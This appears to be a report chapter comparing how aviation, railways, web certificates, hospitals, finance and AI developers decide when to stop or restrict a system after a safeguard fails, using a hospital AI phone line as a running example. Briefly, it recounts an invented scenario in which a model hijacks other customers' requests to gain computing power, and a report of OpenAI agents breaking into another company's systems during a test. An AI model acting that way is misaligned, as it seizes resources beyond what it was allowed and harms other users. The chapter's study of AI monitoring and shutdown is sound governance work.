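### Aviation: the minimum equipment list

An airliner usually has some broken parts, and a minimum equipment list specifies which parts may be out of order when it departs. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves a master list for each type of aircraft. Each airline then writes its own list, which may be stricter but not more lenient. If a part needed for airworthiness is broken and the list does not allow for it, the aircraft stays on the ground until the part is fixed.

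Each entry states how many of an item the aircraft carries, how many must work, and what conditions apply. Some conditions are tasks for mechanics, such as securing a faulty valve in a safe position. Others restrict the flight. An aircraft with a broken weather radar may depart only if forecasts show no thunderstorms or similar hazards on its route, and one with a failed air-conditioning unit may have to fly lower. These restrictions keep the aircraft out of situations where the crew would need the broken item, which is more precise than reducing the number of flights.

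The list also sets a repair interval. The FAA's system has four categories:

| Category | Time allowed for repair |
|---|---|
| A | As stated in the entry for that item |
| B | 3 calendar days |
| C | 10 calendar days |
| D | 120 calendar days |

The time limit is counted in days, starting the day after the crew or mechanics record the fault. Airlines can obtain some extensions, but the presumption is that an acceptable fault does not stay acceptable indefinitely. Without a limit, an operator could come to treat the degraded aircraft as normal.

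The list's entries mostly cover one fault at a time. When several items are broken, the airline and crew must consider how the faults interact and how much extra work they create in the cockpit. The captain may refuse an aircraft that the list allows, but may not accept one that it forbids.

All this applies before departure, when stopping means staying at the gate. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so if something fails in the air, the crew follows emergency procedures and the captain decides whether to divert. The list also covers only equipment, not the people the flight depends on. When the United States ran short of air traffic controllers in 2025, the authorities reduced the number of flights (discussed later).

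### Railways: red by default, then slowly forward

Railway signalling builds the halt into the equipment. In a conventional track circuit, a weak electric current runs through the rails of each section of line and holds a relay in the "clear" position. A train's wheels connect the two rails and divert the current, so the relay drops and the signal behind the train turns red. A broken wire, a dead battery or, in many cases, a broken rail also cuts off the current to the relay and turns the signal red, without the system having to identify the cause.

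The design deliberately fails closed, even though this produces false stops. British engineers distinguish a right-side failure, which leaves the railway more restricted than necessary, from a wrong-side failure, which shows a clear signal when the line may not be clear. Railways accept many right-side failures to make wrong-side failures rare, but they cannot eliminate wrong-side failures. Rust on the rails can stop the wheels from making electrical contact, and a stray wire can feed current to a relay that should have dropped.

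A train driver who meets a red signal on an empty line stops and contacts the signaller. If the signaller establishes that the signal is faulty and that it is safe to proceed, the driver may get permission to pass it, but must go slowly enough to stop short of anything on the track. US rules call this restricted speed and require the driver to be able to stop within half the distance the driver can see, and to go no faster than 20 miles an hour.

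For a longer failure, staff can allow only one train at a time into a section and control entry by telephone. On a single-track line, British railways can appoint a pilotman, who must travel on each train or personally authorise its departure. The pilotman cannot be at both ends at once, so two trains cannot get permission to enter from opposite directions.

The railway's degraded mode replaces the lost safeguard with low speed, the driver's eyesight and spoken permission, none of which depend on it. The hospital that switched to a smaller model but kept the suspect monitor was still relying on the safeguard in doubt. With the railway's substitutes, people sometimes mishear instructions or lose track of which train is where, and far fewer trains can run.

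Stopping can also create danger. Perez treats the railway as an example of a networked stop, in which halting one part affects others. A train held at a red signal blocks those behind it, and passengers who have waited for hours without heating or toilets may climb down on to the track. Letting trains pass a failed signal slowly therefore protects safety as well as the timetable.

### Web certificates: a deadline with no degraded mode

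A certificate authority is an organisation that vouches for the identity of websites by issuing them digital certificates. Browsers use a site's certificate to check that they have reached the real site before they send a password or card number. An authority can revoke a certificate that it issued wrongly. Browsers that check for revocation then warn visitors away, which to the site's owner is an outage.

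The industry's Baseline Requirements give a certificate authority 24 hours to revoke a certificate if its private key has been stolen, because an impostor could use the key to pose as the site. If the certificate merely breaks the issuing rules, the authority generally has five days. The requirements do not allow a period of restricted use comparable to a train's restricted speed.

A software bug at Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority that issues free certificates, tested this rule in 2020. Domain owners can publish a CAA record naming the authorities that may issue certificates for their domain. Authorities have to check the record shortly before issuing. When a request covered several domains that needed a fresh check, Let's Encrypt's software checked one of them repeatedly instead of checking each one.

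Let's Encrypt confirmed a software bug on 29 February 2020, stopped issuing certificates two minutes later, and resumed about two hours after that with a corrected program, as Security Affairs reported in *Let’s Encrypt CA is revoking over 3 Million TLS certificates* (2020). The pause was easy because existing certificates kept working. But the bug had affected 3,048,289 certificates, about 2.6% of those active, and the rules required Let's Encrypt to revoke all the affected ones by 5 March.

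After making a mistake, the certificate authority Let's Encrypt asked Mozilla for an exemption. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and decides which authorities Firefox trusts, replied that it grants none. It said the authority was responsible for deciding whether the harm of complying outweighed the risk of not complying, and it required the authority to justify that decision in public. The exchange is in a report that jaas opened under *Let's Encrypt* on Mozilla's public bug tracker.

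By the deadline, Let's Encrypt had revoked 1,711,396 of the affected certificates, or 56%. It had given 445 of these the highest priority because, when it found the bug, the domains' CAA records forbade it to issue certificates for them, according to Let's Encrypt's *2020.02.29 CAA Rechecking Bug* (2020). It left 1,336,893 in place, and its scans showed that about 65% of these were still in use.

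Let's Encrypt argued that misuse was unlikely because it would have required an unusual sequence of events, and that its certificates expire after 90 days anyway. It also claimed that revoking them would reduce security, because visitors who saw the warnings would search for ways to turn off revocation checks and leave them off, or would learn to ignore warnings. This is plausible, and jaas reported that the top search result for one such error told users how to disable the check, but Let's Encrypt did not measure how many people would follow that advice.

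One argument for revoking certificates on time is that browser users rely on them but have no say in the decision and cannot tell which certificates skipped a check. In its guidance, Mozilla also refuses to accept the explanation that an authority does not consider the fault a security risk, and it requires a timetable and a plan to prevent future delays. The deadline would have little force if each authority could excuse its own errors as harmless. Let's Encrypt also conceded that its reasoning for not revoking on time would apply to any future revocation of millions of certificates. Under that reasoning, the authorities that made the largest mistakes would be the most likely to escape the rule.

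Let's Encrypt continued to revoke certificates as their owners replaced them. By 4 May, 124,940 remained, compared with 532,821 if it had only let them expire, and the last ones were gone on 29 May. Removing the 445 most worrying certificates first and the rest over 12 weeks was a reasonable compromise for this bug. The rules did not provide for this degraded mode, which the organisation improvised within days.

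A larger case followed in 2025. Microsoft PKI Services, which runs Microsoft's certificate authority, had wrongly stated in a policy document that its certificates lacked a technical setting. The certificates had always had the setting and worked as intended. But they did not match the policy, so the five-day deadline applied to the roughly 75 million that were still valid.

Microsoft missed the deadline for revoking the certificates. Revoking them all at once would have created revocation lists of more than 600 megabytes, and some programs unable to process lists that large might have rejected valid certificates too. Microsoft planned instead to revoke them in weekly batches from May to November, by which time many would have expired. One commenter compared prompt revocation to recalling washing machines because of a misprint in the manual. Others asked why a company that controlled the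 keys and had automated renewal was not ready. Microsoft had considered withdrawing the intermediate authorities that issued the certificates, but it had no standby authorities to move its customers to.

Both sides had a point, because a harmless error triggered the rule, but Microsoft's lack of preparation would also have hampered its response to a dangerous one. The industry has responded by requiring preparation instead of relaxing the deadline. In *CA/Mass Revocation Events*, Mozilla told certificate authorities to have a complete plan for mass revocation by 1 September 2025. The CA/Browser Forum (2025), in which authorities and browser makers agree the Baseline Requirements, proposed minimum contents for such plans, including activation criteria, named roles and regular tests.

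Browser makers can impose a stronger sanction by ceasing to trust a certificate authority altogether, as they did with the Dutch company DigiNotar after intruders broke into it in 2011.

### What the rules have in common, and what they assume

| | Nuclear: one diesel generator lost | Aviation: listed item broken | Railway: signal fails to red | Certificates: wrongly issued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
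| **Trigger** | Equipment below the limiting condition | Fault found before departure | Loss of current in the track circuit | Certificate breaks the rules or its key is stolen |
| **Time limit** | 72 hours in the model specifications | Usually 3, 10 or 120 days | None; trains stop at once | 24 hours or 5 days |
| **Permitted degraded mode** | Continued operation with repeated checks | Flight under listed restrictions | Slow movement with permission | None |
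| **Who decides** | The specifications; the company carries them out | The list; the captain may refuse | The signaller permits, the driver proceeds | The authority, under pressure from browser makers |
| **Restart condition** | Generator restored and verified | Item repaired and signed off | Equipment repaired and tested | A new, correctly issued certificate |

The repair times are based on the assumption that the plant or aircraft is unlikely to need the missing safeguard before it is repaired. A standby diesel generator, for example, is needed only if the grid fails. The hospital's monitor checks every reply and normally catches two or three bad ones a night, so 72 hours without it would let through six to nine. Losing a safeguard in constant use therefore calls for either an immediate restriction or a time limit measured in minutes, even if the safeguard is as reliable as a generator.

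The assumption also needs data on how often things fail. The NRC's model specifications call for staff to start each generator every 31 days and run it under load for at least an hour, unless a plant has its own approved schedule. Over many plants and years, such tests produce failure rates. An AI operator could insert bad replies every day and count how many the monitor catches. The result would be less informative than a generator test if the next model version made different errors or if attackers changed their methods to evade the monitor.

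An operator can adopt some other features of these rules without known failure rates. It can require two trained people on shift, check whether the remaining safeguards share a fault, name the person who can authorise an exception, and set a restart test. Restart is a weak point in AI rules. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found none that fully specified when a stopped system may resume.

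A fixed order to stop depends more than other rules on the stopped state being safe. An aircraft parked at the gate has little need for the equipment it is missing. A reactor needs more protection because its fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction ends, so the NRC's model specifications require a working grid connection and a generator even when the reactor is cold. The certificate rules ordered a halt for millions of websites whose owners often had no quick replacement, and these were the rules that operators departed from. AI services with many dependent customers are more like those certificates than like a parked aircraft, unless their operators have arranged a fallback in advance.

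The hospital could still write a rule of this kind. If the monitor stops, software outside the model immediately restricts the line to moving appointments. Within ten minutes, the engineer checks that the same fault has not affected this software or the logs. If the monitor is not back in two hours, calls go to a nurse. Full service returns only after the monitor has caught a set of planted errors. The hospital would have to guess at the ten-minute and two-hour limits, but nuclear regulators also began without precise figures. The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission explained in 1974 why it allowed more time after some failures than after others, but it gave no calculation for the 72-hour figure.

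## Written rules that protect continuity: cybersecurity, hospitals and finance

Technical specifications limit how long a nuclear plant may run without a safeguard. Banking rules instead limit how long a service may be down, and hospitals have procedures for treating patients when their computers fail. Computer security guidance treats an outage as one of several downsides of responding to an intruder. Under all of these, integrity takes priority over continuity at some point, usually when carrying on would spread damage to others or mean relying on untrustworthy data.

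### Containing an intruder

Containment means keeping an incident from spreading, for example by shutting down a system, disconnecting it from the network or disabling some of its functions. The 2012 revision of NIST's *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide* lists six criteria for choosing among such measures. The table applies them to the appointment line on the night of the unexplained login.

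| Criterion | What the engineer would consider |
|---|---|
| Potential damage and theft | Bad medical advice, or disclosure of patients' details |
| Preserving evidence | Whether restarting the monitor would erase traces of the login |
| Service availability | Patients who would get no answer |
| Time and resources needed | One engineer, and perhaps a nurse |
| Effectiveness | Blocking medical advice only, or the whole line |
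| Duration | A workaround for four hours, or one for two weeks |

NIST does not rank the criteria, and they can conflict. Restarting the monitor might restore the check within a minute but destroy the evidence of who disabled it. NIST advises taking a snapshot of a suspect system early, before anyone alters it. If the snapshot takes five minutes, the engineer can switch off medical advice, take the snapshot and then restart the monitor.

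Availability matters much less once the organisation knows an intruder is inside. NIST warns against leaving an attacker in place to watch them, because the attacker may gain more access or break into other systems, and the organisation may be liable for attacks launched from its own machines. The exception is diverting the attacker into a sandbox (an isolated environment where staff can observe safely) after consulting lawyers. The same danger exists if the organisation waits in order to keep a service open. Availability is then a poor reason to do nothing, though it is still a reason to prefer a partial restriction to a full stop.

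Disconnecting a compromised machine can also cause damage. An intruder's program may contact another machine at regular intervals and encrypt or overwrite everything on the disk if the contact fails. NIST therefore tells staff not to assume that a disconnected machine is safe from further damage.

These are difficult judgements to make during an attack, so NIST recommends deciding beforehand which risks are acceptable and writing a separate strategy for each major type of incident. If nobody answers the alarm, it recommends calling again, waiting perhaps 15 minutes, then trying the next level of management, and so on until someone responds. That wait is reasonable for many office systems, but the hospital would need an automatic restriction during it, because too many bad replies could reach patients.

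### What changed in the 2025 revision

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi et al., 2025) is a complete rewrite that replaces NIST's 2012 guide. In 2012, most incidents were narrow and staff usually handled them in a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months. The new version leaves out most detailed instructions because they go out of date too quickly for a fixed document, and it organizes its recommendations around NIST's general framework for managing cybersecurity risk.

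The current version replaces the list of six criteria with a note that criteria make it easier and faster to choose a containment measure, and that they could include the type of incident, how long the measure will last, and risk factors such as the effect on the organisation's functions. Availability is now covered mainly by that last factor. An organisation that wants a checklist will find the superseded version more useful. Responders still have to balance quick recovery against gathering evidence by observing the attacker or investigating more thoroughly.

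The new version gives better guidance on who decides. Nelson and colleagues want the organisation's policy to state which roles may disconnect or shut down equipment. They observe that senior leaders may keep the decision to shut down critical services, but also recommend that everyone with responsibilities in an incident have the authority to carry them out. If only the hospital's chief executive may close the line, someone has to be able to reach the chief executive at two in the morning. Software can take some containment measures automatically, and a cloud provider can be authorised in advance to act for the customer, but the organisation's own staff should always be able to act manually.

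The recommendations for restarting address integrity most directly. Before restoring a system from a backup, staff should check the backup for corruption and signs of compromise. They should then check the restored system and remove the cause of the incident before putting the system back into use. If the intruder first logged in to the hospital's monitor a week ago, restoring last night's copy could also restore the intruder's access.

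Neither version sets a maximum outage or a maximum period of running without a safeguard, and private organisations may use or ignore both.

### Hospitals without their computers

A hospital can't pause its patients while engineers repair its records system. Most hospitals therefore have downtime procedures for working without it. The details vary, but a typical procedure has these steps:

1. A senior person on duty declares downtime and tells the wards by telephone, loudspeaker or messenger.
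2. Staff open a read-only copy of recent records on designated computers and print the lists of medicines and allergies. If that copy is also unavailable or suspect, they have to ask patients, relatives and pharmacies.
3. Doctors and nurses write orders, notes and doses on paper forms. Messengers carry forms and samples to the laboratory, which telephones urgent results to the ward.
4. Pharmacists and nurses replace the checks that the computers normally make. They look for allergies and dangerous combinations of drugs, and a second person confirms the patient's identity before high-risk treatments.
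5. Managers reduce demand by postponing planned operations and asking ambulance services to take some or all emergency patients elsewhere.
6. When the system returns, staff enter what happened in the meantime, starting with whatever the next treatment decision depends on, such as current medicines, doses already given and new test results. They scan or type in the rest later.

The fourth step is easy to overlook. A hospital that loses its records system loses safeguards as well as information, because the software that stores prescriptions also warns doctors about problems with them. Staff can keep the hospital open using paper, but their checks are slower and more likely to miss errors. Postponing operations and diverting ambulances gives them more time for each remaining patient.

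Diversion works only if other hospitals have room and their own computers are running. Even then, a hospital in the United States that has asked ambulances to stay away must still examine anyone who arrives at its emergency department. The statistical studies discussed later cover the effects on patients and neighbouring hospitals.

Returning to electronic records after an outage creates another risk. If a nurse gives a dose at noon and records it on paper, and the electronic record comes back at one o'clock without it, a colleague may give the dose again. Wards therefore need a set time when the electronic record becomes authoritative again, and someone has to check it against the paper record before then. Appointment lines have the same problem when clerks have moved bookings by hand.

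Official advice on how long a hospital should be able to work this way depends on the kind of outage. The 2016 edition of the US government's SAFER guide to contingency planning suggests that wards keep enough paper forms for at least eight hours, which would cover a failed server or a difficult upgrade. In 2023 the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, advised hospitals to plan for a cyberattack that leaves them without technology critical to life and safety for four weeks or longer. Ireland's health service took even longer to recover fully from a 2021 attack (discussed later).

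The four-week plan has to cover more than the eight-hour one. The hospital needs extra staff for the slower work, a way to pay employees and order supplies, and people on every shift who know how to prescribe on paper, which younger doctors may never have done.

During an attack, hospitals sometimes take working systems offline so that malicious software cannot reach them. Their downtime procedures let them give up the availability of the computers to protect the integrity of the records and devices. A good continuity plan therefore lets an operator stop sooner. In the expected-cost model, a rehearsed fallback that halves the cost of an outage lowers the threshold for stopping from 16% to 8%.

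### Impact tolerances in finance

UK financial regulators ask firms to plan for disruption. A firm must identify its important business services, meaning those whose disruption could cause intolerable harm to customers or threaten the financial system. Paying wages into customers' accounts could be one. Firms must plan around the service that the customer receives, so a bank cannot satisfy the regulator by showing that each of its computers has a spare.

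The firm sets the impact tolerance for each service at the point where further disruption would cause intolerable harm. It then maps the people, technology, premises and suppliers that the service needs, and tests whether it could stay within the tolerance in severe but plausible scenarios. Shelby notes that the transitional period ended in 2025, so firms now have to meet their tolerances rather than work towards them. An AI system that supports an important business service belongs on the firm's map.

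The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), one of these regulators, limits the duty in its handbook. A firm must be able to stay within its tolerance, but should generally not do so if that would increase the risk of harm to its clients, the financial system or the orderly working of markets. A bank that can reopen its payment service in time, but suspects the balances are wrong, should therefore keep it closed. Applied to AI services, the distinction between being able to resume and having to resume lets a regulator penalise an operator for having no fallback without pushing it to restart a system it does not trust.

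The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has imposed similar duties on financial firms since January 2025. Firms must identify their critical or important functions, keep and test continuity plans, and manage their dependence on technology suppliers. For each function, they set a recovery time objective, which is how quickly it should be restored, and a recovery point objective, which is how much recent data they can accept losing.

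DORA also protects integrity during recovery. Firms must check and reconcile their data when recovering from an incident, and activating a backup must not endanger the security of their systems or data. They must also design network connections that they can cut instantly to stop an incident from spreading.

### Resuming within two hours

The strictest time limit applies to financial market infrastructures, such as the payment systems and clearing houses through which banks and traders settle what they owe each other. If one stops, a bank waiting for money may be unable to pay its own debts, and the failure can pass from bank to bank. CPMI-IOSCO's *Guidance on cyber resilience for financial market infrastructures* (2016) is a joint publication of an international committee of central banks and the international organisation of securities regulators. Under it, an infrastructure should design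 and test its systems so that, even in "extreme but plausible" scenarios, it can safely resume critical operations within two hours of a disruption and complete settlement by the end of the day.

Under the guidance, operators should still use judgement about when to resume, so that the risks to themselves and connected firms do not escalate, while bearing in mind that settlement by the end of the day is crucial. They should also plan for missing the two-hour target, for instance by processing the most important transactions first or, where it is safe, working manually.

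Two hours is very little time to find out whether an intruder has changed anything. In 2016, Central Banking's *Experts question CPMI-Iosco cyber guidance* reported that industry sources considered rapid resumption after an extreme attack difficult and even dangerous. Allowing operators to use their judgement partly addresses this concern, but an operator that waits must defend the delay while its customers are short of cash. A later assessment found that a small number of infrastructures had no plans designed to restore critical systems within two hours in extreme scenarios, according to The Full FX's *CPMI Reports Highlights “Serious” Cyber Security Concern in FMIs*.

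CPMI-IOSCO's *Cyber resilience toolkit* (2026), a set of voluntary suggestions, comes closer to the critics' view. It warns that an infrastructure that simply resumes within two hours may return to the vulnerable state in which it was attacked. It also acknowledges that meeting the target will probably depend on whether the data are intact, because reconciling corrupted data can take a long time.

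The toolkit describes how to recover from corrupted data. Staff first work out when the breach began, then look for a "golden point", the last state of the data and systems they know to be sound. They can return to that point and rebuild everything that has happened since, which is slow but thorough. If the corruption is limited, they can instead correct the live data and continue from a state they do not fully trust. Both options are easier if the infrastructure has kept a separate copy of every instruction it received, which the 2016 guidance also recommended.

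An AI operator that rolls back to an older model is also looking for a golden point. The hospital would need the model, its instructions and the monitor's settings as they were before the intrusion, plus a separate record of the night's calls to rebuild the bookings. Rolling back only the model would not help if the intruder had changed the monitor.

Another suggestion is a second facility that performs the core functions with different technology, so that one flaw does not disable both. The hospital lacked this independence when its degraded mode relied on the suspect monitor. CPMI-IOSCO cautions that such a facility may offer only part of the normal service, and that the added complexity and cost can undermine the resilience it was meant to provide.

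According to the toolkit, the operator should resume only after it has removed the root cause completely, checked that the restored systems work and the data are correct, and confirmed that the attack has not spread to connected firms. A trusted third party should verify this last point. These checks would often take longer than two hours, so the toolkit also suggests ways to settle payments in the meantime. The operator can extend its opening hours, process urgent transactions partly by hand, or offer a reduced service to the most critical institutions.

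Sometimes the compromised party is a customer. Cutting off a hacked bank protects everyone else, but the bank may then miss a payment even though it has the money. The toolkit recommends publishing in advance objective criteria for disconnecting and reconnecting firms, and giving disconnected firms another way to learn what they owe and pay it. A developer that suspends a hacked customer's access to a model could likewise keep a separate channel open for the customer's most urgent work.

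### Trading halts: a stop with a set length

US stock exchanges halt all trading when the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies, falls sharply from the previous day's closing level.

| Fall in the index | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. to the close at 4 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 7% (Level 1) | 15-minute halt | Trading continues |
| 13% (Level 2) | 15-minute halt | Trading continues |
| 20% (Level 3) | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day |

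If the index closed at 6,000 the day before, the thresholds are 5,580, 5,220 and 4,800. Each 15-minute halt can happen only once a day, so after a Level 1 halt the index must fall to the 13% threshold before trading stops again. Level 1 halts occurred on four days in March 2020.

The exchanges introduced market-wide halts after the crash of October 1987 to give investors time to take in the news and decide what to do. Nobody has to establish that prices are wrong or that a system has failed before a halt begins. Nobody has to decide when to resume after a Level 1 or Level 2 halt either, because the rule sets how long it lasts. But traders know the thresholds in advance, so they may rush to sell as the index approaches one. The statistical studies discussed later examine whether they do.

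A short automatic pause would suit an AI service when the main shortage is human attention, for example when alerts arrive faster than staff can read them. A 15-minute pause would not fix a broken monitor, so in that case the operator could keep the automatic trigger but require a test before restarting the service.

### Tolerances for wrong answers

Unlike trading halts, which respond to what the market is producing, most continuity rules respond to whether a service is running. As noted earlier, Shelby objects that an AI service that stays up can give wrong answers without breaching a tolerance measured only in downtime. He blames this partly on a division between rules on whether a system is safe, fair and accurate, including the EU's AI Act, and rules on whether a service survives disruption, including DORA and the UK regime. Different departments usually handle the two sets of rules,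 so a firm may test a model for bias without considering what the firm would do if the model became unavailable.

The objection applies more to common practice than to the text of the UK rules. The FCA's definition of an impact tolerance requires a length of time but allows other measures, and the FCA advises firms to consider the loss of data integrity. A bank could therefore already set a limit on wrong decisions. Shelby adds that such a limit should be a standard part of the tolerance for any service that depends on AI, and that reaching it should trigger the fallback.

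He sorts AI components by how critical they are and how easily the firm could manage without them. A component is substitutable if the firm could switch to another model or provider within an acceptable time. It is degradable if the service could continue in a reduced form or without AI, and irreducible if the firm has no workable fallback. Critical, irreducible components need the most attention, including board scrutiny and work to make them replaceable.

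Two of his invented examples show how a component can move between these classes. A bank whose chatbot answers customers' first questions can fall back on its call centre until it cuts too many of the centre's staff, as the hospital did when it dismissed its night clerks. In the other, a firm replaces its fixed rules for spotting suspicious payments with a machine-learning model. If it then discards the old rules, it has nothing to use when the model drifts. Keeping them up to date would cost money every year, but would give the firm a fallback that does not share the model's faults.

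Shelby also wants firms to add up their dependence on each provider. Three uses of the same model may each be unimportant, yet losing them all at once could be serious. If the model is unavailable, the chatbot's fallback cannot be another product built on it.

He does not say how many wrong answers should count as a failure, and choosing that number is harder than choosing a maximum outage. Suppose the hospital's line normally gets 0.5% of medical questions wrong, and the hospital wants to know quickly if that rises to 5%. Every hour it asks the line a new random set of 50 questions, and sends calls to a nurse if two or more answers are wrong. This catches the rise within the first hour 72% of the time, but a line working normally will fail the test by chance about once every 38 hours. If the hospital waits for three wrong answers, false alarms drop to about one every 20 days, but the chance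 of catching the rise in the first hour drops to 46%.

An outage is obvious, but any threshold for correctness trades false stops against missed failures. A hospital can reduce both by asking the AI more test questions, if it has reliable answers to compare the results with. It can also use a lower threshold for a less disruptive response, such as a second test, and a higher one for withdrawing the AI's advice.

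Shelby's framework is still a proposal. His examples are stylised, his categories are qualitative, and he does not report any firm having used the framework during an incident.

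## What AI developers' policies, product defaults and laws say

Shelby wrote his framework for firms that use AI. AI developers have published policies too, but these mostly cover the earlier decision of whether to train or release a model. A hospital that rents a model for its appointment line also needs to know what the developer will do if a safeguard fails while patients are on the phone.

### A plan for models already in use

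O'Brien and colleagues took up this question in 2023. Their framework is for a developer that discovers a danger after release and still controls who can use the model. It can't help with a model whose weights, the numbers that training produces, are on the internet for anyone to download. The work has four stages:

1. Preparation: the developer works out how the model could cause a catastrophe, sets thresholds for acting, agrees fallbacks with customers, and writes a response plan that names who decides.
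2. Monitoring: staff test the model, read reports from users and outsiders, and separate real incidents from false alarms.
3. Execution: staff contain the incident, look for its cause, alert the authorities, and move customers whose work is critical to safety on to their fallbacks.
4. Recovery: the developer decides whether it can repair the model, tests the repair, preferably with outside help, and reviews why its earlier checks missed the problem.

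Responses to an incident range from blocking one user to shutting down the model. A shutdown can mean withdrawing the model from the market, cutting the power, destroying the model, or keeping it offline until independent reviewers approve its return. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a low threshold for mild responses, such as filtering outputs, and a high one for shutdown, which matches the expected-cost model.

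Much of the preparation that O'Brien and colleagues recommend concerns customers. In its contracts, the developer should reserve the right to restrict the model and require customers in high-stakes fields to keep a fallback. Any uptime guarantee should include exceptions, because a penalty for downtime would give the developer a reason to restore a dangerous model too soon. During an incident, the developer should contact safety-critical customers first, and it may later offer refunds or credits. O'Brien and colleagues admit that customers may ignore the fallback requirement or build a poor one. They also expect companies to become less willing to withdraw models as more customers depend on them. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days, before many users depended on either.

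One of their invented scenarios shows how an automatic trigger can act later than expected. Between one and two in the morning, a model gives irrelevant answers to about 15% of requests, and over the next hour the share rises to 30%. Software cuts off all but a few essential customers once users mark 3% of answers as unsatisfactory. But people see only about a tenth of the bad answers, because other programs use the rest. If the software counts complaints as a share of all answers, it acts only when 30% of answers are bad, about two hours after the problem began.

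By five o'clock the security team suspects a hack but does not yet know that the model itself is hijacking other customers' requests to gain computing power. The chief executive and the head of information security are asleep, so the team's leader consults the written plan and orders a full shutdown. Afterwards the developer refuses to fall back on an older model until it has checked that model for the same behaviour.

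Developers now do several of the things in this plan, though not necessarily because of it. OpenAI has an incident response plan for AI safety. Anthropic released its Fable 5 model behind classifiers that pass requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, and reserved a less restricted version for approved organisations, as Perez describes. Restricting groups of users has proved harder. When the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two models, the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone (discussed later).

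### What the frameworks require of a running model

The largest developers publish frameworks for managing severe risks. The table separates their promises about training and release from what they require once a model is in service.

| Developer | Before training or release | When a safeguard fails in service |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Assess the risks and justify going ahead; delay in some competitive situations | Keep safeguards as described, or record and report noteworthy departures |
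| OpenAI | Withhold a model whose remaining risk is too high; halt development at the highest capability level | Investigate, and contain the incident if necessary, under an internal plan |
| Google DeepMind | Withhold a model whose remaining risk is too high | Nothing specific, on Perez's reading |

Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months describing its models' dangers and safeguards. It must then either keep its practice consistent with the report or track and report noteworthy departures, generally in a later report. It should also try hard to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase the risk, but this standard does not apply to temporary changes.

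If a classifier fails for one night, the general rule does not require Anthropic to stop the model. Each report can describe the situation as of a date up to 30 days before publication. If the failure happens just after that date, the first report to cover it may not appear for seven months. The reports are useful to a researcher studying whether safeguards work, but a hospital relying on them would learn about the failure too late to act.

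The promise is firmer on preventing help with known chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic commits to maintaining or improving its current protections, including classifiers at least as robust as its first set of a particular type. A long classifier outage would break that promise, but the policy does not specify what Anthropic would have to do with the model during the outage. The promise covers models in service, so Perez slightly overstates the gap when he concludes that the policy does not address a model already running. He is right that the policy does not require Anthropic to stop the model if the promise is broken.

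OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets Californian and European requirements. When staff, users or automated monitoring detect a possible incident, a team assesses its severity, notifies colleagues, investigates, and acts to contain it if necessary. The published version does not specify which failures require a restriction and which require a stop.

OpenAI also records why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable and lists foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. The failure of an important classifier could be one. For models covered by EU law, OpenAI reassesses the risk and updates its report on the model as appropriate. It sets no limit on how long the model may run in the meantime, whereas a nuclear operator in a comparable position would have a deadline for repairs.

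OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its system for managing severe risks, focuses on safeguards for future, more capable models. According to the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "High" capability level triggers security controls and, in some fields, safeguards against misuse. At the next level, "Critical", OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. According to Perez, it has not promised to halt a service if those safeguards later fail.

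OpenAI began revising this framework in August 2026, after its agents broke into another company's systems during a test. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused its largest planned training run of one kind while it strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described work on monitoring, alignment and containment at every stage of training. These measures matter to the public because a model in training can attack outsiders, but they do not settle what happens to a product that already has customers.

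Under its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind judges a model's remaining risk partly by how likely its safeguards are to be circumvented, deactivated or subverted. But Perez found that the framework's only response to an unacceptable risk is to withhold deployment. The framework therefore has no procedure for responding when a safeguard fails.

### Anthropic's conditional pause

Anthropic previously made a simpler public commitment, described in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. Under the first version of the policy, the company would pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation.

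On 24 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) replaced that policy with a third version. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic no longer commits to following the industry-wide recommendations if its rivals do not. Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. It says that if one paused while the rest continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the cautious company would lose its ability to do safety research.

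The remaining commitments to delay depend on what competitors are doing. For example, Anthropic will delay development and deployment if it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The delay lasts until Anthropic can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. If a decision to go ahead depends heavily on comparison with rivals, it needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its public mission.

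The news outlet Transformer titled its report on the change "The end of voluntary pauses". One objection is that a promise to pause matters most when competition is fierce, and this one lapses then. Another is that Anthropic judges for itself whether it has a lead. Anthropic would reply that a promise never gave much protection if keeping it would make the world less safe. Neither side can test its claim, because the effect of a pause depends on how rivals would respond.

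Anthropic's argument is much weaker when applied to a brief failure in a running service. A developer that stops training for a year may lose its place in the industry, but one that restricts a model for a night while it repairs a classifier will not. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a developer may lose some customers this way, and suggest that developers could share such losses through a mutual fund like those in shipping. The risk of losing customers is a reason to arrange compensation and fallbacks, but it does not show that a short stop would make the world less safe.

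### Who may stop a model, and who may restart it

Carlucci and colleagues found nobody named in developers' public documents as having the power to pause or restrict a model. Current policies name more people, but mainly to approve releases. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, for example, approves decisions about training and deployment, and decides jointly with the chief executive whether a risk assessment is adequate. The governance section of Anthropic's policy names no deputy for either and does not specify who may withdraw a model at night or restore it the next day.

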